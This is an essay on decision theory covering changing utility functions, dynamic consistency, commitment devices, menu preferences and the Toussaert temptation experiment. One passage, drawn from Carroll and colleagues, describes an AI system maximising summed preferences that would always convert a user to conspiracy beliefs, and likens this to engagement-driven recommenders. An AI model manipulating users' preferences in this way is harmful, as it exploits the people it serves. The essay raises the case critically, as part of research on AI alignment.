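# Changing utility functions, commitment between subagents, and the limits of expected-utility theory

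## Utility functions that change and agents made of parts

Decision theory studies how an agent, usually a person, chooses or ought to choose among options whose results may be uncertain. Its standard form, expected-utility theory, describes the agent by its beliefs about how likely various outcomes are and by a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the agent wants more. Theorists normally treat that function as fixed. Strohmaier and Messerli observe in *Preference Change* (2023) that, for most of its history, decision theory has studied rational choice by assuming that preferences don't change.

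People lose old tastes and pick up new ones, have conflicting preferences at the same time, and occasionally try to change what they want. Whether expected-utility theory can describe such agents depends on two easily confused questions: what its axioms require, and what it would mean for the theory to "represent" someone.

### Utility and the axioms behind it

For choices among certain outcomes, utility numbers represent only the order of an agent's preferences. If an agent prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, the values 3, 2 and 1 describe its preferences as well as 100, 2 and 1 do. For gambles, the order is not enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) compares a coin toss for a prize worth 2 or 4 with a coin toss for a prize worth 0 or 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first toss looks better. Relabelling the 5 as a 10 keeps the prizes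 in the same order but raises the second average to 5, so the second toss then looks better.

Frank Ramsey in 1926, and then John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, got around this by measuring how strongly an agent wants something by the risks it will take to get it. Suppose Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff has a utility of 1. If the agent is indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok would be at 4, and the agent's preferences would be the same. As a result, two people's utilities do not share a scale, so without some further assumption, a bigger number for one of them does not mean a stronger want.

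The expected utility of a lottery is the utility of each prize times its probability, added up: EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … An *expected-utility maximiser* is an agent that chooses as if maximising this sum for one fixed utility function. Why rank lotteries by the average, and not by the worst case, say? Von Neumann and Morgenstern answered by putting four conditions on preferences between lotteries:

- *Completeness*: of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
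- *Transitivity*: an agent that finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, finds C at least as good as A.
- *Continuity*: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B.
- *Independence*: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged.

They proved that an agent meets all four conditions exactly when there is a utility function whose expected value ranks every lottery as the agent does. This function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. So the preferences come first, and the theorist derives the utilities from them.

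All four conditions have critics. Completeness implies that a rational person must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people reaching the age of sixty, which is far from obvious. Continuity looks absurd to people who say they would never risk death for $10, although the same people will cross a road to pick up a $10 bill. Transitivity has the best-known defence, the money pump, in which a series of trades leaves an agent with circular preferences certain to be worse off.

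Independence is the axiom people most famously violate. Suppose one ticket drawn from 100 decides a prize. Many people prefer a sure $2,400 to an option that pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2–34 and $2,400 on tickets 35–100. If tickets 35–100 instead pay nothing under either option, the choice becomes a 34% chance of $2,400 against a 33% chance of $2,500, and many of the same people switch to the chance of $2,500. The only change was to tickets on which the two options pay the same amount. No utility function over dollar amounts fits both choices. This is the Allais paradox, named after the French economist Maurice Allais, who introduced it in the early 1950s.

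### Dynamic consistency

Each of the four axioms constrains an agent's ranking at a single moment. None of them connects the ranking an agent has on Monday with the one it has on Tuesday. Connecting them requires a further assumption, *dynamic consistency*, under which the plan an agent prefers now is still the one it prefers when the time comes to act on it.

A simple discount rule can make an agent's preferences inconsistent over time. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019) describes an agent that values money t days away at 1/(1+t) of its face value. Suppose the agent can have 16 on Tuesday or 30 on Wednesday. On Monday it values the 16 at 8 and the 30 at 10, so it prefers to wait. On Tuesday it values the 16 in full and the 30 at 15, so it takes the 16. The agent's ranking is complete and transitive on each day, and Miller and Yampolskiy conclude that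 its preferences are consistent with rationality as economists define it. Their definition leaves out lotteries, but adding the continuity and independence axioms would not rule out the reversal, because the agent can rank gambles by expected discounted money on each day and still change its preference overnight.

Economists mostly avoid the problem by assuming that a payment t periods away counts for δᵗ of its face value, with δ between 0 and 1. An agent choosing between X one period from now and Y two periods from now prefers X if δX > δ²Y. One period later, it prefers X if X > δY, which is the same inequality, so its preference does not reverse. Paul Samuelson, who proposed the rule in 1937, stressed that his assumptions were arbitrary. Almost every other form of discounting produces reversals.

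When the agent's information is the only thing that changes between plan and action, dynamic consistency has an exact form. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) adds it as a separate axiom to an otherwise static framework. Let f and g be plans, E an event, and fEg the mixed plan "f if E happens, g if it does not". Under the axiom, the agent finds f at least as good as g after learning E if and only if it found fEg at least as good as g beforehand.

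An expected-utility maximiser that updates its beliefs by Bayes's rule satisfies this automatically. The plans fEg and g differ only where E happens, so

EU(fEg) − EU(g) = P(E) × [EU(f given E) − EU(g given E)],

and as long as E has some probability, the comparison before and the comparison after must come out the same way.

That calculation drops everything outside E, which is where independence comes in, and where an agent with the Allais preferences gets into trouble. Howard Raiffa made the point in 1968, and Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, reviews it. With the tickets above it goes as follows. Split the draw into two stages: the agent first learns whether the ticket is one of 35–100, and chooses only if it is not. What remains is $2,400 for sure against a 33/34 chance of $2,500. An agent that takes the sure money breaks the plan it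 favoured when tickets 35–100 paid nothing, and an agent that gambles breaks the plan it favoured when they paid $2,400. (This assumes that by the later stage the agent has stopped caring what the other tickets would have paid, an assumption some theorists reject.)

The economist Peter Hammond turned this kind of observation into an argument for expected utility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he showed that among agents who plan by predicting their own later choices, only a fully Bayesian one can choose whichever path looks best at the start and always follow it to the end. Hammond and Zank's *Rationality and dynamic consistency under risk and uncertainty* later examined how far independence and related conditions follow from assumptions about behaviour in decision trees.

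An agent whose tastes change can satisfy all four axioms at every moment and still abandon its plans, even in a problem without risk.

### New information, new tastes and mixed tastes

Standard expected-utility theory can already account for some changes in what an agent wants. In Strohmaier and Messerli's example, someone who hopes to fill a gap in the philosophical literature learns that introductions to preference change are scarce, and may then start wanting to write one. Writing it is a means to the original goal, so the theory can represent the new want as a change in probabilities, with the same utility function over final outcomes.

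Their other example is harder to treat this way. A child who wanted to be a firefighter grows up to prefer tax accountancy, but may not have learned anything new about fires. Here the ultimate utility function has changed. A *malleable utility function* is one that changes over time, whether through outside causes or by the agent's own choice. Miller and Yampolskiy's impatient agent has a mild form of one, since its function over dated payments differs between Monday and Tuesday although nothing has happened except the passing of a day. Strohmaier and Messerli treat as tenable the view that fundamental change never occurs and only information changes. That is hard to believe about cravings, because a person may know everything relevant about a drug before the first dose and still want it differently after the tenth.

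An agent can also have several utility functions at once, as when a diner wants dessert and also wants to lose weight. Theorists often describe such an agent as made of *subagents*, parts with preferences of their own. A subagent may be one of several interests held at the same time, like the diner's, or it may be the agent at one particular time, a "self". Miller and Yampolskiy quote a passage in which Daniel Kahneman described a person's history as a succession of separate selves. They conclude from it that disagreeing with one's past self is no more irrational than disagreeing with another person.

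Unlike successive selves, the diner's two interests do not take turns choosing, and the diner's preferences may have gaps. A common way to represent such gaps is to replace the single utility function with a set of them. An option is ruled out only if some alternative does at least as well by every function in the set and better by at least one. If one function ranks the dessert first and another ranks the diet first, neither option rules out the other. The agent neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them, so completeness fails. A malleable utility function does not by itself produce this result, because the agent may have a complete ranking at each moment.

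### The potential addict

Hammond published an example in 1976 that isolates the change of taste. In Lotito's retelling, a person is considering whether to start taking an addictive drug. She would most like to take it while it is harmless and then stop, but she is certain that if she starts, she will become addicted and seriously harm her health. The three outcomes are that she abstains (a), tries the drug and stops (b), or becomes addicted (c). Hammond used the same letters in a different order.

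His argument depends only on the rankings, but illustrative numbers make it easier to follow. Before trying, her utilities are b = 10, a = 6 and c = 0. After trying, they are c = 8 and b = 3, and abstaining is no longer available. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, the 6 means that beforehand she would be indifferent between abstaining for sure and a lottery with a 60% chance of b and a 40% chance of c.

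What happens next depends on how she deals with the reversal.

*Naive choice*, also known as myopic choice, means ignoring the fact that one's preferences will change. A naive agent sets out for b because it offers 10, but after trying the drug she compares 8 with 3 and becomes addicted.

*Sophisticated choice* means predicting the change and planning around it. She works backwards from the later choice. If she tries the drug, she will then pick c, which is worth 0 to her now. Abstaining is worth 6, so she abstains. Robert Strotz had already drawn this contrast for consumers in 1956.

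*Resolute choice* means carrying out the original plan despite the change. She tries the drug, feels the craving, and stops because that was the plan. The philosopher Edward McClennen formalized this idea in 1990, mainly for choices under risk.

She might also use a *commitment device*, an arrangement made in advance that removes a later option or makes it less attractive, so that she carries out her plan. If the device removes c, only b remains. If it instead attaches a penalty to c worth more than 5 on her later scale, c falls below 3 and she stops without needing resolve.

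| Chooser | Plan | Result | Value by her present utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | b | c | 0 |
| Sophisticated, no device | a | a | 6 |
| Resolute | b | b | 10 |
| Sophisticated, with a device | b | b | 10, less the cost of the device |

Binding herself is therefore worth up to 4 now to the sophisticated chooser, who would get 10 instead of 6. The naive chooser would gain more, getting 10 instead of 0, but she would give up nothing to bind herself because she sees no problem to solve. An unreliable device can still be worth using. If it works with probability p and otherwise leaves her addicted, trying the drug is worth 10p, which exceeds the 6 from abstaining when p is above 0.6.

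Ulysses faces a decision with the same structure, and he already has a way to commit himself. He would most like to hear the Sirens unrestrained and then sail home, but he knows that if he is free when he hears them, he will stay on their island. He therefore has himself tied to the mast. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, this involves some humiliation, which he accepts because he prefers getting home humiliated to staying on the island.

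The figure of 4 measures the device's value by her present utilities only. By her later utilities, the device replaces an outcome worth 8 with one worth 3, a loss of 5. The two scales have no common unit, so one cannot weigh the 4 against the 5 and conclude that there is a net loss. Somebody has to decide which function to use. *Strategic Attribute Learning* (2024), a study of how people gather information when their preferences may later change, makes the answer depend on the cause of the change. The initial function seems right if the change comes from giving in to temptation, and the changed function seems right if it comes from altered circumstances such as illness or parenthood. Addiction looks like temptation, so it is reasonable to use the earlier utilities in this example. Using them would be much less convincing if the same numbers described having a child.

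The other caution is that the table's resolute row only defines resolute choice for now, and leaves open whether anyone whose tastes have changed can choose that way. Lotito presents stopping at b as what a resolute agent would do in Hammond's example. But the Stanford Encyclopedia denies that resolute choice differs from sophisticated choice for someone like Ulysses, whose attitudes really change, and finds it hard to see what it could mean to choose against one's own preferences at the time.

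### Four meanings of "represent"

Can expected-utility theory represent the potential addict? It depends on what the utility function is supposed to range over.

On the narrowest reading, the theory represents an agent if one fixed utility function over ordinary outcomes explains all of its choices. The theory can't represent the potential addict in this sense, because the function would have to rank b above c to explain her plan and c above b to explain what she does after trying the drug.

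A more generous reading defines the utility function over whole histories, or over policies, which are complete plans for what to do at every point. "Becoming addicted after having planned to stop" can then have a different utility from "becoming addicted". The Allais choices can be handled the same way if "nothing, when $2,400 was certain" counts as a worse outcome than plain "nothing". The Stanford Encyclopedia raises the worry that every apparent violation of expected-utility theory can be redescribed like this. A function that gives 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else will always fit, so we learn little about an agent from the fact that some function over histories fits it.

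We also have to choose which function over histories to use. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study how an AI system's actions can alter a person's preferences. In one of their examples, the system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories, which he never wants to see beforehand but always wants to see once converted. Choosing a utility function over histories turns this into an ordinary optimisation problem, but Carroll and colleagues point out that including Bob's state of mind in the description of the world does not settle which of his two evaluations should count. The same problem arises for the potential addict. If we score each history by the function she starts with, trying and then stopping is best. If we use the function she ends with, and assume a common scale for the sake of the example, addiction gets 8, abstaining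 6 and stopping 3.

A utility function can also be defined over *menus*, which are sets of options from which the agent will choose later. Preferences over menus therefore reflect what the agent thinks of its own future choices. An agent whose tastes never change has no reason to want a smaller menu, because it can always ignore the extra options. The sophisticated addict does have a reason, since before trying the drug she values the menu {b} at 10 and the menu {b, c} at 0, whereas the naive chooser values both at 10. Observers can therefore use menu preferences to test for foresight. *Anticipating preference reversals* (Le Yaouanq, 2015) does this by comparing people's rankings of menus in one period with what they pick from the menus later. A sophisticated person chooses the right commitments, while a naive one misses some that would have helped.

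Finally, one can replace the single utility function with several and model the agent as a game between selves. The potential addict becomes two players. Her present self first chooses whether to try the drug, and if she tries it, her later self chooses between stopping and addiction. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) identifies sophisticated choice with the non-cooperative solution, in which each self does the best it can given what the later ones will do, and resolute choice with a cooperative arrangement between the present self and the future ones. *Who Are I* (2021) describes a pair of approaches. One takes the conflicting preferences as given and looks for the equilibrium strategies that result. The other requires that plans hold up over time and looks for preferences under which they do.

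Four views differ on how much of this the standard theory can accommodate. The first is that a single larger utility function, defined over histories or something richer, is enough. The second is that successive selves are players in a game and no single function describes them all. The third is that a rational agent can simply keep its plan. The fourth is that a *coalition*, a set of subagents that choose jointly under an agreed rule, is a different kind of agent from an expected-utility maximiser.

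## The view that one larger utility function is enough

*De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (Stigler and Becker, 1977) proposes that tastes are stable over time and similar between people. On this view, the utility function of someone who enjoys music more every year, or needs more heroin every month, only seems to change, and an economist who sees behaviour change should keep looking for a change in prices or incomes. Stigler and Becker didn't claim they could prove this, but they thought it would explain more than the usual approach, which they disliked because research stops as soon as someone puts a change down to taste.

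### Stable tastes and accumulated experience

Stigler and Becker attach utility to "commodities" that a household produces for itself from bought goods, time and skill, rather than to the goods themselves. For the music lover the commodity is music appreciation, M, and her utility is U(M, Z), where Z covers everything else. The amount of M she gets depends on how long she listens and on her stock of "music capital", which grows with education and past listening. Suppose a novice needs an hour of listening to produce one unit of appreciation, and an experienced listener needs twenty minutes. The experienced listener consumes more appreciation because each unit now takes her less time, while U has stayed the same.

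With heroin, the capital runs down. The commodity is euphoria, and each use makes later euphoria more expensive to produce. If a unit of euphoria takes one dose at first and three doses later, a user who cuts back from six units to four still doubles her heroin use, from six doses to twelve. Her use rises only if her demand for euphoria is inelastic, meaning that she cuts back less than proportionally when the price rises. Stigler and Becker concluded that inelastic demand causes heroin addiction, the reverse of what most people assume.

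This is a good account of escalating use, but it doesn't cover the potential addict, who wants to try the drug and then stop, but knows she won't stop. Stigler and Becker's user has one plan and sticks to it. If she foresees the damage and starts anyway, their account implies that preventing her would make her worse off. She would never pay for a device that took the drug away, because the utility function that ranks her plan best today will still rank the rest of it best tomorrow. The fact that some people pay to remove their own options is evidence against this form of the view.

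### Scoring a whole life

Stigler and Becker's utility function already takes some history into account, since the value of an hour of listening depends on earlier hours. The general version assigns a number U(h) to every complete history h, which includes what the agent wanted at each moment. As with the potential addict, it is difficult to say what U should be.

One natural answer is to score each moment by how well it suits the person at that moment, and then add up the scores. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) examines this answer as the "Unchanging Utility Solution", connects it with Stigler and Becker, and starts with a case where it works. On Monday a friend offers to bring you a tub of ice cream on Friday. Early in the week you prefer lemon sorbet, but on Fridays you prefer dark chocolate. You should obviously ask for the chocolate, and it seems wrong to say that your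 values will change by Friday. All week you value the pleasure of eating, and only the source of that pleasure changes. The same point explains the joke Pettigrew's brother, who hated broccoli, once made when he refused to learn to like it because he would then end up eating it.

The method does worse with careers. Aneri, one of Pettigrew's invented characters, has to choose between training for the police and working as a conservation officer. She values conformity only slightly more than self-direction, so she would find police work frustrating. But people's values tend to adapt to their jobs. If she joined, she would come to value conformity much more, and the job would then suit her slightly better than conservation suits her now. If she chose by adding up the moments, she would join the police. Pettigrew objects that this ignores what she values today. He asks what it would mean to value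 something if you'd accept any change in your values that got you more of whatever you then valued.

Carroll and colleagues give a more troubling numerical example of the same kind. Bob's first exposure to conspiracy theories scores −100 because he judges it before he is converted, and each later exposure scores +100 because he judges it as a convert. Over three or more steps, an AI system that maximises the total will always convert him. They argue that recommender systems trained to maximise engagement over time pursue roughly this total, since each click reflects the user's state of mind when clicking.

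Moment-by-moment scoring can also undervalue long projects. Pettigrew's Chinara is thinking of writing a novel. While she writes, she will badly want to have written one, though she won't much value the writing itself, and once she has finished she will no longer care. She never has what she wants at the time she wants it, so her total is higher if she doesn't start. Yet it would be strange to call her irrational for working towards something she wants.

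Chinara's problem goes away if each self scores the whole history instead of only its own moment. All the selves who are writing give a high score to a history that includes the finished book, and those scores count even though the self who finally holds a copy is indifferent. Pettigrew says he does not object to this version, because it is a special case of his own proposal.

### Adding up one's selves

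Pettigrew treats a person's past, present and future selves as a group with a single decision to make. He distinguishes *local* utilities, which record what a self values at a particular time, from *decision-making* utilities, which the person should use to choose. The second are a weighted average of the first:

U(h) = w₁u₁(h) + w₂u₂(h) + …

with one term for each self in the history. (John Harsanyi's theorem about groups of people leads to a sum of the same shape.)

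Which life scores higher for Aneri can depend on the weights given to her present and later selves. Suppose her present self values the conservation life at 7 and the police life at 2, while the police officer she might become values the police life at 8. If she goes into conservation, her values don't change, so both selves value that life at 7, and its weighted score is also 7. The police life scores 2w + 8(1 − w), or 8 − 6w, where w is the weight on her present self. With equal weights, conservation scores 7 and the police life scores 5. The police life scores higher only if w is below 1/6.

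Doubling all of the police officer's utilities leaves her preferences unchanged, but the police life then gets 16 − 14w, and with equal weights it wins by 9 to 7. So the sum is meaningful only if the selves' utilities are on a common scale. One repair Pettigrew considers is the Zero-One Rule, which sets each self's worst outcome at 0 and its best at 1. This gives a definite answer, but it assumes that every self has the same amount at stake. A self who could be fairly content with any of the available lives would count as much as one who would find most of them unbearable.

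Even with a common scale, someone has to choose how much weight each self gets. Blandine wanted for years to play in a band, then lost all desire to and took up physics. On the same day, friends invite her to join a band and a university offers her a place. If each year's self counts equally, the years of wanting to be a musician may outweigh what she wants now, when she has to choose, which looks wrong. For Fernando, the conflict is with a future self. His pension scheme offers to send 10% of his payments to effective charities after he retires, and he can't reverse the decision later. He likes the idea now but expects that by retirement he'll prefer to give the money to his children. Whether he should bind himself depends on how much weight his present self gets against his retired self.

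The weights also determine whether Pettigrew's agent is an expected-utility maximiser in the ordinary sense. Pettigrew notes that if the weights are equal, the decision-making utilities never change, even though the local ones do. The same holds for unequal weights tied to fixed dates. But if Fernando gives double weight to whichever self is choosing, his decision-making function changes as he gets older, and at retirement he may regret a commitment he made by the same rule. Pettigrew thought the moment-by-moment sum failed to give Aneri's current values special importance, but a person who does give her current values that importance will tend not to have one fixed decision-making function.

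A person might avoid the weighting by asking which values she would *like* to have, but this doesn't help when her wants about her wants change too. Giang values seriousness and not frivolity, but he'd like to care about frivolity a little more, and spending time with his friend Gail would probably bring that about. Pettigrew thinks the approach handles this case well. But someone who would rather stay childless, and is glad to feel that way, may become a parent who loves parenthood and is glad of that instead. Asking about third-order wants only raises the same question again.

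### Preferences over menus

Pettigrew's method needs utilities for selves who may never exist. Preferences over menus avoid this difficulty, because they all belong to the present agent.

If she knows her later tastes and faces no temptation, a menu is worth as much as the best thing on it. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, relaxed this. He kept the assumption that a menu is at least as good as any part of it, but allowed two menus combined to be strictly better than either one. The economist Sadowski writes the resulting formula as

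V(A) = Σ μ(s) · max u_s(x),

where the sum runs over possible future tastes s, μ(s) is the weight on each taste, and the maximum is over the options x in menu A. Take a diner who is equally likely to be in the mood for fish or curry tonight, and who gets 6 from the dish that suits her mood and 2 from the other. Booking a table at a fish restaurant is worth 4 to her, and so is a curry house. A restaurant that serves both is worth 6. Her taste will change between booking and eating, or at least she thinks it may, and one fixed function over restaurants describes her perfectly well.

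V, however, depends only on the product of μ(s) and u_s, so her choice of restaurant can't show whether she thinks a curry mood is likely, or thinks it unlikely but expects it to be strong. Seeing what she orders over many nights would help to separate the two. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, identified more by letting menus contain lotteries as well as sure things. The agent's ranking of menus then fixes an essentially unique set of possible future preferences, each an expected-utility preference. They also allowed for future preferences that the agent would rather guard against, so their model can represent a wish to commit.

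### Paying to remove an option

Guarding against a future preference is the subject of Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*. Their agent has two utility functions over the things she might consume. The commitment utility u ranks them as she would if she could settle the matter in advance. The temptation utility v measures how strongly each one pulls at her when it is in front of her. A menu A is worth

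V(A) = max (u + v) − max v,

with both maxima taken over the options in A. Faced with the menu, she picks whatever has the highest u + v. The gap between v for the most tempting option and v for the one she picks is the cost of self-control.

Suppose salad has u = 4 and v = 0, and a burger has u = 1 and v = 2. A menu with only salad is worth (4 + 0) − 0 = 4, and one with only the burger is worth (1 + 2) − 2 = 1. If both are available, she orders salad because it has the higher u + v, 4 against 3. But the burger is the most tempting option, with v = 2, so the menu is worth only 4 − 2 = 2. She would therefore give up as much as 2 units of utility to have the burger removed, even though she orders salad either way.

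As the burger becomes more tempting, she loses more utility by resisting it, until v reaches 3. Above 3, she gives in. With v = 4, for instance, the burger scores 5 and the alternative scores 4. The menu with both is then worth 5 − 4 = 1, the same as a menu with only the burger. Removing the burger is worth 3 to her, however much more tempting it gets.

Gul and Pesendorfer proved that an agent's ranking of menus fits this formula exactly when it meets four axioms. Three are the usual ones, applied to menus: a complete and transitive ranking, continuity, and independence. Independence for menus also assumes that she doesn't care whether an uncertainty resolves before or after she chooses from the menu. The fourth axiom, *Set Betweenness*, is new. It requires that if menu A is at least as good as menu B, the two combined are no better than A and no worse than B. The idea is that an option she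 doesn't choose can only hurt her, by tempting her, and that only the most tempting option matters.

According to Gul and Pesendorfer, this agent's preferences don't change between morning and lunchtime. She ranks pairs of a menu and a choice from it, and she ranks salad with a burger available below salad with nothing else available. She is dynamically consistent but still wants to commit, whereas Stigler and Becker's user never wants to.

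The model also partly solves the problem of scale in Pettigrew's sum. When the agent has some self-control, u and v share a unit, so a theorist may rescale them only by the same factor. Her willingness to swap one menu for another determines the rate of exchange between u and v. But if she always gives in, as the potential addict does, her choices no longer determine that rate, and a theorist can rescale u and v separately. For such agents, Gul and Pesendorfer use a second formula, in which the agent picks the option with the highest v and then judges the result by u. This formula reproduces the potential addict's valuations of her menus. They also have to weaken continuity, since a tiny increase in an option's temptation can make her give in instead of resisting, which makes the value of the menu jump.

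For agents who always give in, the second formula predicts the same behaviour as Strotz's model of sophisticated choice under changing preferences, so their behaviour can't show whether they have one enlarged preference or two successive ones. The models differ in what they imply about welfare. In Strotz's model, removing a temptation is good for the earlier self and bad for the later one, so there is no clear-cut gain. Gul and Pesendorfer's agent is simply better off without the temptation. They reach this conclusion by treating the earlier ranking as the agent's own and the later one as a mere urge. The formula doesn't help someone who doubts this in a particular case, such as that of Pettigrew's prospective parent.

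### An experiment with a tempting story

Gul and Pesendorfer's main formula can describe someone who resists a temptation but would still prefer not to have the option. A standard model of changing preferences can't, because it assumes that only final consumption matters, so removing an option you won't choose gains you nothing. *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices* (Toussaert, 2018) investigates how common such people are.

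She ran six sessions with 120 participants at New York University. Each participant first wrote down a strange or incredible thing that had happened to them. An assistant picked the most entertaining story, and the experimenter opened it in front of everyone and looked surprised. Participants then learned their main task, which was to watch a four-digit number that changed every second for about 45 minutes. At five random moments the computer asked for the last number shown, and a correct answer earned $2. Anyone who read the winning story during the task would be paid for only four of the five prompts.

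Before starting, participants ranked three menus: no access to the story, guaranteed access at the cost of one payment, and the freedom to decide during the task. Half the time, they got the free choice regardless of their ranking. Otherwise, the computer drew a menu at random, with better odds for the ones they had ranked higher. This gave people a reason to rank honestly, and it let Toussaert observe how people behaved when they got the free choice despite preferring not to have it.

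Three menus can be ranked in thirteen ways if ties are allowed, so random ranking would produce each about 7.7% of the time. Forty-three people (35.8%) gave the self-control ranking, with no access first, free choice second and guaranteed access last. Only 2.5% gave the ranking of someone who expects to give in, with free choice and guaranteed access tied at the bottom. Toussaert then asked how much money or how many extra minutes of the task people would give up to get a menu they had ranked higher. Of the 43, 58% would pay something to lose the free choice, though the group's average was only 14 cents out of a possible 50. When she treated people who wouldn't pay as indifferent, the self-control group fell to 28 people (23.3%).

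The ranking alone doesn't prove that self-control took effort. An agent who has no self-control but is only sometimes tempted can rank menus the same way. In the salad example, suppose she values her meal by u alone, and eats the burger with probability 2/3 when both are available. The menu with both is worth (1/3 × 4) + (2/3 × 1) = 2, as before. The two agents differ in how often they eat burgers, so Toussaert also asked participants to guess, for a $2 reward, whether someone with the same ranking as theirs would read the story. Only one of the 43 guessed yes. Of the 27 who faced the choice, one read the story, compared with 25% of the other participants. These results fit effortful resistance much better than occasional lapses.

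The evidence that resisting temptation is a burden is weaker. Among people with no access to the story, 51.7% answered all five prompts correctly, compared with 32.2% of those who could choose to read it. Because people's own rankings affected which menu they got, Toussaert adjusted for this and found a gap of about 19 percentage points, which was only marginally significant. She warns that her sample was too small to detect modest differences. The stakes were also low, a stranger's anecdote against at most $2, so the experiment provides little evidence about drugs. A later experiment, *Information and Temptation* (2023), found a similar pattern with a different temptation. Nearly half of its participants ranked menus as if they were tempted by information they didn't want, and few of them later made choices inconsistent with their earlier preferences.

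### Does the enlarged theory rule anything out?

Any behaviour, however foolish, maximises some utility function over histories, so the claim that an agent maximises one predicts nothing. The enlarged theory makes predictions only if it restricts which utility functions an agent can have.

Critics have made a similar criticism of the more specific theories. Gene Callahan, writing for the Mises Institute in 2001, complained that Stigler and Becker had defined changes of taste out of existence by relabelling them as changes in consumption capital. Gul and Pesendorfer recall in a footnote Mark Machina's observation that one can "resolve" the dynamic inconsistency of agents who violate expected utility by redefining their preferences over a large enough space. They say that they are doing the same thing in a different setting.

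Stigler and Becker argued that their theory involved "more than a simple change in language" because it had consequences that the usual one lacked. In their analysis, a tax on a harmfully addictive good hardly reduces its use by addicts, while a tax on a beneficially addictive one reduces it a lot. Advertising works by changing what buyers believe they will get from a product, and firms gain more from it when demand for the underlying commodity is more elastic. The usual theory gave a firm in a perfectly competitive market no reason to advertise at all. These are real predictions, but they test the assumption about how experience affects production and prices. Stigler and Becker point out that one can restate the music example by saying that listening raises the marginal utility of later listening. An economist who preferred to call that a change of taste could use the same equations and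 make the same forecasts.

Pettigrew's sum is a recommendation, so it doesn't need to predict anything. It does forbid choosing a life if every self scores another available life higher. When the selves disagree, as Aneri's do, suitable weights can justify either choice, so only the argument for particular weights can guide the decision.

Menu theories are easier to test, because each rules out some of Toussaert's thirteen rankings. The table below shows how many rankings each theory allows and the percentage of her participants whose rankings fit it. The percentages are ranges because she grouped the rarest rankings together.

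| Theory | Where the menu with both options must rank | Rankings allowed | Participants who fit: first ranking | Participants who fit: after payment choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best option only | Level with the better single option | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9–17% | 39–45% |
| Kreps | Level with the better one, or above it | 6 of 13 (46%) | 43–51% | 56–62% |
| Gul and Pesendorfer | Between the two, or level with either | 7 of 13 (54%) | 52–59% | 69–75% |

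In the first rankings, participants satisfied Set Betweenness only slightly more often than the 54% expected from random ranking. At least 49 of the 120 participants violated it. Most of these put the free choice strictly first, as Kreps would expect of someone unsure what they will want, and eight put it last, below even guaranteed access to the story. Toussaert suggests that these eight may expect to feel guilty about giving in when they could have resisted. The fit improves if unwillingness to pay is counted as indifference, but largely because this moves many people into the group with no temptation to explain. The stronger evidence for Gul and Pesendorfer's theory is narrower. The self-control ranking, which both of the other theories in the table forbid, appeared 43 times, when chance would have produced about nine.

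Gul and Pesendorfer knew that Set Betweenness was restrictive. They mention that temptations might accumulate, so that someone who can resist cake or crisps alone struggles when both are available. A menu with both temptations would then be worse than a menu with either one alone, which the axiom doesn't allow. In *Temptation-Driven Preferences* (2009), Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini argue that the axiom excludes plausible kinds of temptation like this, and they offer two axioms in its place. One requires that, for every menu, the agent would like to commit in advance to something on it.

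Loosening the axioms lets the theory describe more people, but it also means that fewer observations could refute it. If we allow both the wish for flexibility and the wish for commitment, with no limit on how they combine, each of the thirteen rankings fits some function over menus, so no result in Toussaert's experiment could have counted against the theory. Only richer data, such as rankings of menus of lotteries that violate independence, could refute a theory that general.

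## The view that successive selves are players in a game

The alternative to enlarging the utility function is to give up on finding a single one and model the person as a game between her successive selves, each in control for a while. The tools come from the theory of games between separate people. This game is unusual in that the players move in a fixed order, so an earlier self can take options away from a later one but never the reverse.

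### Strotz's consumer

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagined a consumer with a fixed stock to use up over a fixed period. She ranks plans by adding up the utility of what she consumes at each date, with a weight that depends on how far away the date is. Strotz found that she generally won't follow the plan she first judged best if she is free to reconsider it, even when her later desires and means are just what she expected. On each new date she is, in his words, "a different person with a new discount function", because the weights now depend on distance from that date.

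He described three types of consumer. The *spendthrift* is a naive chooser, who makes a new best plan whenever she reconsiders and follows it only until she reconsiders again. The other two are sophisticated. The *precommitter* binds her later selves, either irrevocably or by arranging a penalty. The *consistent planner* cannot bind herself, so she discards every plan she would later abandon and picks the best of the rest.

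Strotz thought precommitment was common. He took his own salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, although nine would have earned him more interest. He thought people didn't precommit more often because they are unsure what they will want and what they will be able to get, so they will also give something up to keep their options open.

His main result is that exponential discounting is the only rule based on delay that guarantees consistency. If F(n) is the weight on something n days away, with F(0) = 1, then the next two days have weights F(1) and F(2) today, and will have weights F(0) and F(1) tomorrow. The consumer will divide her consumption between those two days as she planned only if the ratio of their weights stays the same, so F(2)/F(1) = F(1)/F(0), and therefore F(2) = F(1)². Repeating the argument for later days gives F(n) = F(1)ⁿ, which is exponential discounting.

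The result applies only to discounting based on delay. Strotz might give extra weight to champagne on September 26 because it is his birthday, and this causes no reversal, since the date stays the same as it gets closer. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) extended the result to agents whose way of discounting changes with age. Such an agent is consistent exactly when its weights at any later time are its original weights multiplied by a constant. An agent that cares equally about everything up to a fixed date is therefore consistent, but one that always cares equally about the next ten periods and nothing later is not, because at every step it starts to care about a period it previously ignored.

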